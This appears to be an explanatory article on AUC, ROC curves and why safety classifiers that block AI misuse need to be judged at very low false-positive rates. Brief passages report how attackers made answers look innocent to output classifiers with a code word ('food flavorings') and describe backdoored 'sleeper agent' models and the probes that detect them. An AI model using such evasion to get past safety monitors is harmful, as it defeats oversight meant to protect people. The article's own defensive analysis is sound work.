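# AUC and safety classifiers that must run at a very low false-positive rate

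## Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a classifier ranks one class of items above another. Researchers use it to compare medical tests, spam filters, fraud detectors and safety classifiers, which score a prompt, an answer or a whole conversation with an AI system for misuse or harm. A safety classifier that blocks what it flags needs a cut-off on its scores, whereas AUC averages over every possible cut-off. Developers often set the cut-off so high that at most about one harmless exchange in a thousand exceeds it.

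### What a safety classifier reads and what a flag does

An input classifier scores the user's prompt before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer alone, and an exchange classifier scores the answer together with the prompt that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers for its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because attackers had found ways to make the answer look innocent by itself. For example, they had the model write "food flavorings" in place of the names of reagents, a code that an output classifier cannot interpret without the prompt.

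A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the monitored language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or a piece of one). The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put such probes into its Gemini products. In a finished product, the input can also include much more than the user's last message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on the company's Fable models cover files, web search results and stored memory, so text that a user never typed can trigger a block.

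The classifier gives each input a score, a single number that is higher for items that look more harmful. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores above it. Classifiers that monitor an answer while the model is writing it produce a new score every few tokens. A single score above the threshold stops the rest of the answer, so the highest score determines whether the exchange is flagged.

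The operator decides what happens after a classifier flags an exchange. The simplest response is a refusal. In Anthropic's Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, most blocked requests go to an older, less capable model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026); users who switch this fallback off see the conversation pause instead. A flag can also put the exchange in a queue for human review, or escalate it to a better classifier that uses more compute, an arrangement called a cascade. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe has two thresholds. Exchanges below the lower one pass, exchanges above the upper one count as attacks, and a large language model classifies those in between. A threshold that only triggers escalation can be fairly low, because a false alarm there uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal.

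### Rates from a table of counts

In this hypothetical example, a classifier with a fixed threshold has processed 10,000 exchanges, and we know which ones were harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign items that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Together, these two rates are the classifier's operating point. The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, 1% in this table, and the flag rate is the share of all items that the classifier flags, 1.79%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%.

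TPR and FPR each come from a single row of the table. Precision comes from a column, which mixes harmful and benign items, so it depends on how many of each there are. Accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, also depends on this mix. Accuracy here is 98.81%, but a program that never flags anything would score 99%. Yang and Ying's survey *AUC Maximization in the Era of Big Data and AI* (2022) warns against accuracy on unbalanced data for this reason.

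These rates also depend on who defines "harmful". Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope of its rules. In August 2026 those rules still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons. When Fable 5 passes a vaccine researcher's virology question to the weaker model, the question is not counted in the FPR, because the classifier was right by Anthropic's definition.

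### An ROC curve from ten exchanges

A different threshold would have given a different table. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the operating points for all thresholds, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) explains how to draw the curve using only the order of the scores. The items are sorted from highest score to lowest, and the curve takes a step up for each positive item and a step to the right for each negative one.

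This example uses five harmful and five benign exchanges. The last two columns of the table give the operating point when the threshold is just below that row's score.

| Score | Exchange | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | harmful | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.91 | harmful | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.84 | benign | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.76 | harmful | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.65 | harmful | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.52 | benign | 0.8 | 0.4 |
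| 0.40 | benign | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.33 | harmful | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.18 | benign | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.06 | benign | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the classifier flags nothing. It climbs two steps to a TPR of 0.4, moves right one step, climbs two more steps to 0.8, moves right two steps, climbs the last step to 1.0 and runs right to the top right corner, where the classifier flags everything.

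The area under this staircase consists of five columns, one per benign exchange, each 0.2 wide. Their heights are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0, which add up to 4.0, so the AUC is 4.0 × 0.2 = 0.80.

The AUC can also be calculated without the curve, by counting pairs. Five harmful and five benign exchanges make 25 pairs of one harmful and one benign exchange. The harmful exchanges at 0.97 and 0.91 outscore all five benign ones. Those at 0.76 and 0.65 outscore four each, and the one at 0.33 outscores two. That makes 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20 correctly ordered pairs out of 25, which is again 0.80.

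The agreement is no accident. The height of a column is the share of harmful exchanges that score above the benign exchange at that step, so adding up the columns is a way of counting the correctly ordered pairs, one benign item at a time. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-Unlabeled Data*, write the general statement as follows, where s is the score, x⁺ a random harmful item, x⁻ a random benign one, and FPR⁻¹(u) the lowest threshold at which the FPR is no greater than u:

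AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR(FPR⁻¹(u)) du = P( s(x⁺) > s(x⁻) )

The integral is the area, or equally the average TPR when every FPR between 0 and 1 has the same weight. The right-hand side is the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random benign one. (The formula assumes no ties; the usual convention counts a tied pair as half.)

Flach gives a larger example with ten positive and ten negative items. The classifier ranks 80 of the 100 positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUC is also 0.80. But at an FPR of 0.2 it catches at most 70% of the positives, while the classifier in the table above catches 80%.

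### Why AUC became the usual measure

ROC analysis began in radar work in the 1940s and later spread to medicine, weather forecasting and biometrics. Machine-learning researchers have trained models to maximise AUC since the late 1990s. Three properties account for much of AUC's appeal.

AUC needs no threshold, so a research team can compare two classifiers before anyone has decided how many false alarms are acceptable. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) names this as an advantage over accuracy, along with AUC's fixed zero point of ½. The paper's claim that an AUC of ½ always corresponds to a useless classifier is a little too strong. Flach describes a classifier that gives half of one class the highest scores and the other half the lowest. If the divided class is the harmful one, AUC is exactly ½, but a threshold just below the top group catches half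 of all harmful items with no false positives.

AUC also doesn't change with the class mix. TPR depends only on the harmful items and FPR only on the benign ones, so replacing each benign exchange in the table with ten copies doesn't change the curve. 200 of 250 pairs are now in order, which is still 0.80. Precision at a threshold of 0.6, however, drops from 4 correct flags in 5 to 4 in 14. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization*, attribute the wide use of AUC on unbalanced data to this insensitivity. It is convenient for safety work, where harmful examples are rare in real traffic and often make up a much larger share of a test set. But changing the kind of benign items, rather than their proportion, can change the curve, for example if security questions replace recipes.

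The third property is that AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing transformation leaves it unchanged, as *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) notes. A probe's raw sum has the same AUC as that sum rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, and one can use AUC to compare classifiers that score on different scales. Squaring every score in the table leaves AUC at 0.80, but a threshold of 0.6 then catches two of the five harmful exchanges instead of four. AUC therefore doesn't help in choosing the score at which a classifier should start to block.

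### Why blocking needs a very low false-positive rate

Almost everything people send to a general-purpose AI model is benign. On a service with a million benign exchanges a day, an FPR of 1% means 10,000 wrong refusals a day, and 0.1% still means 1,000. Jiang and colleagues say that in malware detection, too, a high FPR is unacceptable even if the TPR is high. Kumagai and colleagues add that false alarms in cybersecurity seriously hinder the work of users and operators.

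Flach's account of how to choose an operating point makes the argument exact. Let p be the base rate, and let a missed harmful item cost M and a false flag cost F. Lowering the threshold is worth it only as long as the ROC curve rises with a slope of at least

(1 − p)F / (pM)

If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as a false flag, that slope is 9,999. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the slope is still about 100. Because TPR cannot exceed 1, an operating point that does better than flagging nothing must have an FPR below 1 divided by the required slope, which is roughly 0.01% in the first case and 1% in the second. The limit disappears only when a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false flag.

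Some developers do think certain misses are that bad. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries because it believed misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also describes a "safety margin" in cybersecurity, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. When researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic trained a new one that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags more benign coding and debugging requests. Anthropic again chose a wider margin for the later Fable 5.1.

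*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users' harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions broke off mid-task. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. A false flag can also cost the user money, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output appears, in the categories where it says its false-positive rates are lowest.

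The benign requests most likely to be wrongly refused are often valuable. Kramár and colleagues observe that harmful cybersecurity prompts look very much like ordinary defensive work and somewhat like everyday programming, which is even more common, so these benign requests rank near the top. To avoid refusing too many of them, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of each blocking classifier so that it refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

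On an ROC plot ten centimetres wide, every operating point with an FPR of 0.1% or less lies within the first tenth of a millimetre. AUC averages a classifier's true-positive rate over the full ten centimetres. How much does it imply about the share of harmful exchanges the classifier catches at an FPR of 0.1% or less? Where it implies too little, what should developers measure and train for instead?

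## What a given AUC implies about detection at a low false-positive rate

To put a number on how little very low FPRs count in AUC, let TPR(u) be the TPR at an FPR of u, and split the area at a limit β:

AUC = ∫₀ᵝ TPR(u) du + ∫ᵦ¹ TPR(u) du

The area under the ROC curve up to an FPR of β is at most β × TPR(β), because TPR never falls as FPR rises, as *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) notes. Since TPR is at most 1, the area up to an FPR of 0.1% is at most 0.001. If a perfect classifier's TPR dropped to zero at every FPR below 0.1%, and nowhere else, its AUC would still be 0.999. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) makes the same calculation for network intrusion detection. If only FPRs up to 0.01% matter, 99.99% of the area is irrelevant and only adds noise to comparisons.

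*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbours raises AUC by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking. In the earlier table of ten exchanges, swapping the benign exchange at 0.84 with the harmful one at 0.76 raises AUC from 0.80 to 0.84. Swapping the benign exchange at 0.40 with the harmful one at 0.33 instead raises AUC by the same amount. But the swap near the top raises the share of harmful exchanges caught without any false positives from 40% to 60%, while the swap near the bottom doesn't change detection at any FPR below 0.4.

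### The lowest TPR that an AUC allows

A high enough AUC still guarantees something about low FPRs, because it leaves little room for failure anywhere. The curve is no higher than TPR(β) to the left of β and no higher than 1 to the right of it, so

AUC ≤ β × TPR(β) + (1 − β)

which rearranges to

TPR(β) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/β

*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (Sameni, 2025) derives an equivalent lower limit and the corresponding upper limit, TPR(β) ≤ AUC/(1 − β), where β is the FPR. With an AUC of 0.99, a classifier must catch at least 80% of harmful items at an FPR of 5%, and at least 50% at 2%. At 1% the guaranteed minimum is zero, as it is for every β below 1 − AUC. At an FPR of 0.1%, an AUC of 0.99 is compatible with any TPR from 0 to 99.1%. Guaranteeing a TPR of 50% at that FPR requires an AUC of 0.9995.

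The worst case behind this bound is an odd-looking curve that stays flat at first and then jumps. Such a curve is mathematically possible. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) shows that any non-decreasing curve from the bottom left corner to the top right is a possible ROC curve. It also shows that the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, exactly when a higher score never goes with a lower probability that the item is harmful. We can reasonably expect this of a good score.

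Concavity gives a better guarantee. A concave curve never rises above a straight line that touches it at the operating point, so the largest possible area belongs to a curve that follows such a line up to a TPR of 1 and then stays there. If TPR(β) is at most one half, the line that gives the most area is the one through the origin. It reaches a TPR of 1 at an FPR of β/TPR(β), and the area it leaves out is a triangle of that width and height 1. So 1 − AUC is at least β/(2 × TPR(β)), or

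TPR(β) ≥ β / (2(1 − AUC)) for β ≤ 1 − AUC

If TPR(β) is more than one half, the inequality still holds, because its right-hand side can't exceed one half in this range. For larger β, the guarantee is 1 − (1 − AUC)/(2β). Psychologists have long used the same geometry to estimate an area from a single operating point. Zhang and Mueller's 2005 formula takes the midpoint between the largest and smallest areas that a concave curve through the point can have. MRC CBU's *Using R to compute A (aprime) and b diagnostics* reproduces the formula as code. Stein proves in *General bounds on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* that the bounds can be tighter for well-behaved curves.

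The table shows the lowest possible TPR for several AUCs.

| AUC | Any curve, FPR 1% | Any curve, FPR 0.1% | Concave curve, FPR 1% | Concave curve, FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 0 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 99.5% | 95% |

The 5% in the row for 0.99 comes from a classifier that ranks every harmful item among the top 2% of benign ones, but orders the items within that group randomly. Its TPR rises linearly from 0 to 100% as FPR goes from 0 to 2%, so it reaches 5% at an FPR of 0.1%.

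Assuming concavity would be risky, though. Gneiting and Vogel observe that ROC curves drawn from real data are typically not concave. A safety classifier's curve can fail to be concave if a group of harmless questions, for example about defensive security, outscores most real attacks. The curve then starts out nearly flat and gets steeper.

### Two scorers whose curves cross

Suppose Scorer A ranks 10 of 1,000 benign items above every harmful item, and ranks the other 990 below every harmful item. Its AUC is 0.99, because each harmful item outscores 99% of the benign items. An FPR of 0.1% allows only one false positive, but the ten highest-scoring items are all benign, so Scorer A detects no harmful items at that FPR.

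Scorer B places 90% of the harmful items above all the benign ones and scatters the other 10% at random among the benign items. The scattered items score higher than benign items in half of the comparisons, so the AUC is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. At an FPR of 0.1%, or even at zero, Scorer B catches at least 90% of harmful items.

Anyone choosing by AUC would pick Scorer A. Gneiting and Vogel proposed the label "very strong" for AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99, which covers both scorers. The two curves cross at an FPR of 1%, where Scorer A's TPR jumps from 0 to 100%, so Scorer A is the better classifier for anyone who can accept one false flag per 100 benign items. An operator who needs a lower FPR could still catch some harmful items by randomly flagging a tenth of all items that score at least as high as the lowest-scoring harmful one. On average, this flags one benign item in 1,000 and 10% of the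 harmful ones.

### Equal AUCs, different spreads

Scorer A is an extreme case, but smooth and ordinary-looking score distributions can differ a great deal too. Let the benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the harmful scores a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Gneiting and Vogel give the AUC for this model, which in this notation is

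AUC = Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An FPR of 0.1% puts the threshold at 3.09, and the TPR there is Φ((μ − 3.09)/σ). The three classifiers in the next table differ in σ, and μ is in each case the value that makes the AUC exactly 0.99.

| σ of harmful scores | μ of harmful scores | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
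|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 99.6% | 71% | 16% | 1% |
| 1 | 3.29 | 97.8% | 83% | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 5.20 | 97.5% | 92% | 85% | 77% |

At an FPR of 10%, the three classifiers catch almost the same share of harmful items, and the one with the narrowest spread is slightly ahead. At an FPR of 0.1%, that classifier catches only 16% of harmful items, while the one with the widest spread catches 85%.

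This happens because the mean harmful score needed for a given AUC depends on the spread. With a wide spread, some harmful items score quite low and lose many of their pairs, so the mean has to be 5.20, far above the threshold of 3.09, for AUC to reach 0.99. With a narrow spread, hardly any harmful items score low, and a mean of 2.60 gives the same AUC. That mean is below the threshold, so the classifier flags a harmful item only if it scores about one standard deviation or more above the mean. The narrow classifier resembles Scorer A because it loses pairs mainly to the few benign items with unusually high scores, while the wide one resembles Scorer B and loses them mainly through a few harmful items with low scores.

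In this model, a TPR of 90% at an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to an AUC of 0.994 for the widest spread, 0.9990 for equal spreads and 0.9996 for the narrowest, so no single AUC could serve as a pass mark for all three.

### An argument from privacy research

The advice to report something other than AUC came to AI alignment from privacy research. A membership inference attack takes a trained model and an example, and predicts whether the example was in the model's training data. If those data are medical records, a reliable answer about even a few people is a breach of privacy. The attack is a classifier whose positives are the training examples, and researchers used to compare attacks mostly by accuracy or AUC.

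*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment to object that accuracy can mislead. One attack identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Another is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same accuracy, but the second is practically useless because it is never certain about anyone. The first has an AUC barely above 0.5, so it would also look harmless if judged by AUC.

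They then showed the reverse problem in a real attack, which guesses that a model was trained on the examples where the model's error is smallest. Against an image classifier, the attack had an accuracy of 60% on a balanced set of members and non-members. It was right about only 48% of the 1% of images it most confidently labeled members, but about all of the 1% it most confidently labeled non-members. Its good average therefore came from the bottom of the ranking, and at an FPR of 0.1% it found no members.

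Carlini and colleagues objected to AUC because it averages over error rates at which nobody would use a membership inference attack. FPRs above 50% contribute more than half of the score, because TPR is highest there. They recommended reporting TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and acknowledged that other areas of computer security already did this. When they re-tested older attacks on the same image data, the one with the lowest accuracy, 53.5%, found the most members at an FPR of 0.1%.

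Many later privacy papers follow the recommendation. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) and *LeakBoost* (2026) report AUC only as a supplement. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes two attacks that both have an AUC of about 0.81, although one finds 25 times as many members as the other at an FPR of 0.01%. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) recommends reporting AUC together with TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 1%, if the test set is large enough for a reliable estimate.

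### The transfer to alignment

The forum post *PSA*, by a researcher with a background in differential privacy (a mathematical approach to protecting training data), applied the advice to a piece by Anthropic about probes for "sleeper agents". Anthropic had trained these models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One of them wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024.

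Anthropic built one of its simple probes from two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful. It answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts defines a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. This probe separated prompts that would trigger bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993, and several similar probes also exceeded 0.99. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953.

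By the first bound above, an AUC of 0.993 guarantees a TPR of at least 86% at an FPR of 5% and 30% at 1%. At 0.1% it guarantees nothing, or 7% if the curve is concave. The forum post raised a similar complaint about Anthropic's graphs. It welcomed the enlarged view of FPRs between 0 and 5%, but readers could only estimate the TPR at 1% from it, and could not do so at 0.1%. Someone with a better probe would have had no published figure to compare it with. The post asked alignment researchers to report TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and to draw ROC curves on logarithmic axes. Researchers behind the sleeper-agent probes agreed in a reply and added a new plot and a table with the TPR at all three FPRs.

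The post justified the transfer by saying, correctly, that rare events matter a lot in both fields, but a tiny TPR has different implications in each. It can be alarming in a privacy attack, because an attack that is certain about one person in a thousand has already done damage. A safety classifier that blocks one harmful request in a thousand is close to worthless. Ignoring most of the ROC curve still makes sense in both fields, because neither the attack nor the classifier is of any practical use at high FPRs.

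### When AUC puts classifiers in the right order

If one classifier's curve lies above another's at every FPR, it has the higher AUC and is the better choice at every operating point. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) gives this as the intuitive motivation for AUC. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) adds that the classifier with the higher curve must also be more useful when one considers how bad each kind of error is, but that no general conclusion follows if the curves cross. Two curves can cross even when one has a higher AUC, so one has to look at the curves themselves.

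In the model with normal distributions, the ROC curves of classifiers with the same σ never cross, so AUC ranks them correctly. But small differences in AUC can correspond to large differences in detection. For σ = 1, AUCs of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to TPRs of 22%, 58% and 90% at an FPR of 0.1%. When AUC is close to 1, rounding can hide such differences. An AUC that rounds to 0.99 can be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, and over that range the TPR at the same FPR rises from 49% to 71%. Several of Anthropic's probes had AUCs clustered in this range.

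McDermott and colleagues defend weighting all ranking mistakes equally, as AUC does, when comparing classifiers whose eventual use is still unknown. When false positives are known to be especially harmful, they recommend a measure that gives more weight to mistakes among the highest scores. That recommendation plainly applies to a safety classifier that blocks requests.

Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, compared four common anomaly detection methods on many datasets. The average ranking of the methods was nearly the same under AUC as under TPR at an FPR of 1%. They concluded that AUC is probably seldom badly misleading, though they couldn't rule out such cases. Choosing a method and its settings by AUC reduced TPR at that FPR by an average of 2.4% of the best achievable value, and by 5.2% when anomalies made up 5%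 of the training data. These losses are modest, but 1% was the lowest FPR they tested, and the antivirus experts they consulted tolerate about 0.01% at most.

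## What training on an AUC surrogate loss guarantees

Developers can use AUC to choose between finished classifiers or train a classifier to maximise it. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, in which the training program calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change a loss, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work with AUC itself, because a tiny change in the weights almost never reverses the order of two scores, so the number of correctly ordered pairs stays the same and the gradient is zero. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, add that direct optimisation often leads to NP-hard problems, which have no known polynomial-time algorithm.

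### Replacing the count of misordered pairs

The usual solution is a surrogate loss, a smoother function φ of the score difference t = s(x⁺) − s(x⁻) between a harmful item x⁺ and a benign item x⁻. Training minimises the average of φ(t) over all such pairs. The table lists four common choices of φ and their values for a badly misordered pair, a tied pair and two correctly ordered pairs.

| Loss | φ(t) | t = −2 | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
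|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misordered pairs (1 − AUC) | 1 if t < 0, ½ if t = 0, else 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential | e^(−t) | 7.39 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−t)) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Squared | (1 − t)² | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the logistic loss, each pair pushes its harmful item's score up and its benign item's score down with strength 1/(1 + e^t), where t is the harmful score minus the benign score. The strength is 0.88 at t = −2, 0.5 for a tie and 0.05 at t = 3, so pairs in the wrong order count most. A benign item that outscores most harmful ones gets a strong downward push from nearly all its pairs. A gradient step adds up the pushes and changes the weights to follow them as well as the model allows. With the exponential loss, the strength has no upper limit as t falls. With the hinge loss, it is the same for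 every pair with t below 1 and zero for the rest. The squared loss pushes the two scores back together when t exceeds 1.

A training set with 1,000 harmful and 100,000 benign items contains 100 million pairs. The squared loss avoids going through them, because its average over all pairs equals

(1 − (m₊ − m₋))² + v₊ + v₋

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean scores of the harmful and benign items, and v₊ and v₋ the variances. Jiang and colleagues call it the most popular surrogate and use it in their own method. *Online AUC Optimization Based on Second-order Surrogate Loss* (2025) goes further in this direction and replaces the whole average over pairs with a single loss built from statistical moments. The formula also exposes a weakness, however. Two scorers with the same means and variances have the same squared loss, even if one of them puts many more benign items at the very top. The logistic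 version also remains in use, for example in *Geographically Regularized AUC-Maximizing Personalized Federated Learning* (2026).

### When a surrogate leads to the best AUC

Let η(x) be the probability that item x is harmful. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the same question about a toxin can come from a poisoner or a pharmacist. The highest achievable AUC is then below 1, and a scorer reaches it by ranking items from highest to lowest η.

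Gao and Zhou call a surrogate loss consistent with AUC if, for every distribution of items and labels, any sequence of scorers whose average surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value also has an AUC that approaches its highest possible value. The lowest possible loss is the lowest across all scoring functions, including those that a given network cannot represent. The average is over the true distribution, which amounts to having unlimited data.

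Gao and Zhou prove that a surrogate loss φ is consistent with AUC if it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at t = 0. The exponential and logistic losses meet these conditions. The squared loss doesn't, because it rises beyond t = 1, but *AUC Optimisation and Collaborative Filtering* (2015) cites a separate proof that it is consistent. The hinge loss isn't differentiable at t = 1, and Gao and Zhou show that it is inconsistent.

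Their argument needs only three items, A, B and C, which are equally common and are harmful with probabilities of 40%, 45% and 60%. For any two of them alone, the expected hinge loss is lowest when the riskier item scores exactly 1 higher. Minimizing the loss on every pair would require B to score 1 more than A, C to score 1 more than B, and C to score 1 more than A. This is impossible because the first two gaps put C 2 above A.

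Training has to compromise, and the compromise can be to give two items the same score. The expected hinge losses of the three pairs add up to 1.28 when A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, but only to 1.17, the minimum, when they score 0, 0 and 1. The tie between A and B lowers AUC from 0.589 to 0.578, and more data would not help. If the probabilities are 40%, 55% and 60%, minimizing the hinge loss ties the two riskiest items instead, so no threshold can flag one without the other.

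In practice this is a fairly minor defect. Rounding off the corner of the hinge loss, even slightly, makes it consistent. Even the ordinary hinge loss leads to the best AUC if every item is either certainly harmful or certainly benign. The defect only affects data with uncertain labels, such as requests that could serve either attack or defence.

*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious inconsistency in the training of language models with GRPO. In this method, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The paper measures how often a model is more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one, which is an AUC with correct answers as the positives. During training, accuracy rose while this AUC steadily fell.

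Their explanation is that GRPO's gradient matches that of a pairwise AUC loss with φ(t) = −t. This loss has the same slope everywhere, so it pushes a pair that is already far apart in the right order as strongly as a misordered one. Gao and Zhou's proof does not cover this loss, even though −t meets their conditions as written: it is convex, differentiable and non-increasing, with a negative slope at zero. The proof also assumes that some scorer attains the lowest loss, and −t has no lowest value. If correct answers score higher on average, multiplying all scores by a growing positive number lowers the loss without limit and without changing the order of any pair.

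Wang and colleagues switched to the logistic loss and added a filter for answers that were probably right by luck or wrong because of a small slip. On six mathematics benchmarks, the new method improved the AUC of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by up to 15%, with accuracy equal to or better than GRPO's.

### Cross-entropy aims at the same order

Developers usually train safety classifiers with cross-entropy, which scores one item at a time, although researchers have also tried a smoothed AUC for a probe. If the classifier gives an item a probability q of being harmful, the loss is −ln q for a harmful item and −ln(1 − q) for a benign one. Its average is lowest when q equals η for every item, and sorting by η gives the best AUC. Agarwal (2012), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses*, turned this into a bound:

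AUC* − AUC ≤ √E / (√2 · p(1 − p))

AUC* is the highest achievable AUC, E is how far the average cross-entropy is above its minimum, and p is the base rate. The same bound holds for the per-item exponential loss. So both losses are consistent with AUC, even though they are computed on single items rather than pairs.

The bound gets looser when harmful items are rare. The factor in front of √E is 2.8 for a base rate of 50% and 71 for 1%. These factors somewhat overstate the difference, because the cross-entropy is also smaller when harmful items are rare. Kotlowski and colleagues had earlier found a bound without this factor by giving the two classes equal total weight in the loss. Agarwal objected that the right weights depend on the base rate, which the algorithm isn't given. This matters less to developers who assemble their own training set and can count the harmful items in it. Reweighting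 also doesn't change the ideal order, because it multiplies every item's odds of being harmful by the same number.

Gao and Zhou found an especially close link between per-item and pairwise training for the exponential loss. AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers, minimises this loss item by item, and RankBoost minimises it pair by pair. With unlimited data, both methods maximise accuracy as well as AUC, provided RankBoost's scores get a suitable threshold. Switching from the per-item to the pairwise loss can therefore change only how close a real classifier gets to the ideal and where on the ROC curve it falls short.

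### The ideal order is best at every false-positive rate

The order that maximises AUC also gives the highest possible TPR at every FPR, including 0.1%. To see why, suppose a classifier can tell four kinds of request apart but has to order requests of the same kind at random.

| Kind of request | Share of harmful items | Share of benign items | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.05% | 800 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.05% | 400 |
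| 3 | 30% | 0.9% | 33 |
| 4 | 10% | 99% | 0.1 |

An operator who can accept an FPR of 0.1% can wrongly flag up to 0.1% of benign items in order to catch harmful ones. The last column shows how much TPR each kind adds per percentage point of FPR. For kind 1, it is 800 points. Whatever the FPR limit, the best plan is to start with the kind that has the highest ratio and go down the list until the FPR reaches the limit. This catches 40% of harmful items at an FPR of 0.05%, 60% at 0.1% and 90% at 1%.

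This ratio, the likelihood ratio, increases with η, so ordering requests by it is the same as ordering them by their probability of harm. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule with the same FPR catches more harmful requests. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* uses the lemma to show that the ROC curve of η is nowhere below that of any other scorer. Because only the order of the scores matters, a classifier with badly calibrated probabilities can still be ideal.

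Clémençon and Vayatis, in *Overlaying classifiers*, derive the slope of the ideal curve at the point where the operator flags everything with η above q:

(1 − p)/p × q/(1 − q)

The required slope derived earlier was (1 − p)F/(pM), where M is how bad a miss is and F is how bad a false flag is. If we set the ideal scorer's ROC slope at threshold q equal to this, the base rate p cancels, leaving q/(1 − q) = F/M. An operator who considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a false flag should therefore block every request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. Operators who weigh the two errors differently can use the same ideal scorer with different thresholds.

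With unlimited data and a model that can represent any scoring function, then, AUC and detection at a low FPR don't conflict at all.

### How much detection a small shortfall can cost

Real classifiers fall short of the ideal. Because the ideal ROC curve is nowhere below the actual one, the shortfall in AUC is exactly the area between the two curves, as Clémençon, Limnios and Vayatis (2021), in *Concentration Inequalities for Two-Sample Rank Processes with Application to Bipartite Ranking*, point out. Call this area ε. As with AUC itself, the worst case is that all of it lies between an FPR of 0 and β, and then the average loss of TPR over that range is

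ε / β

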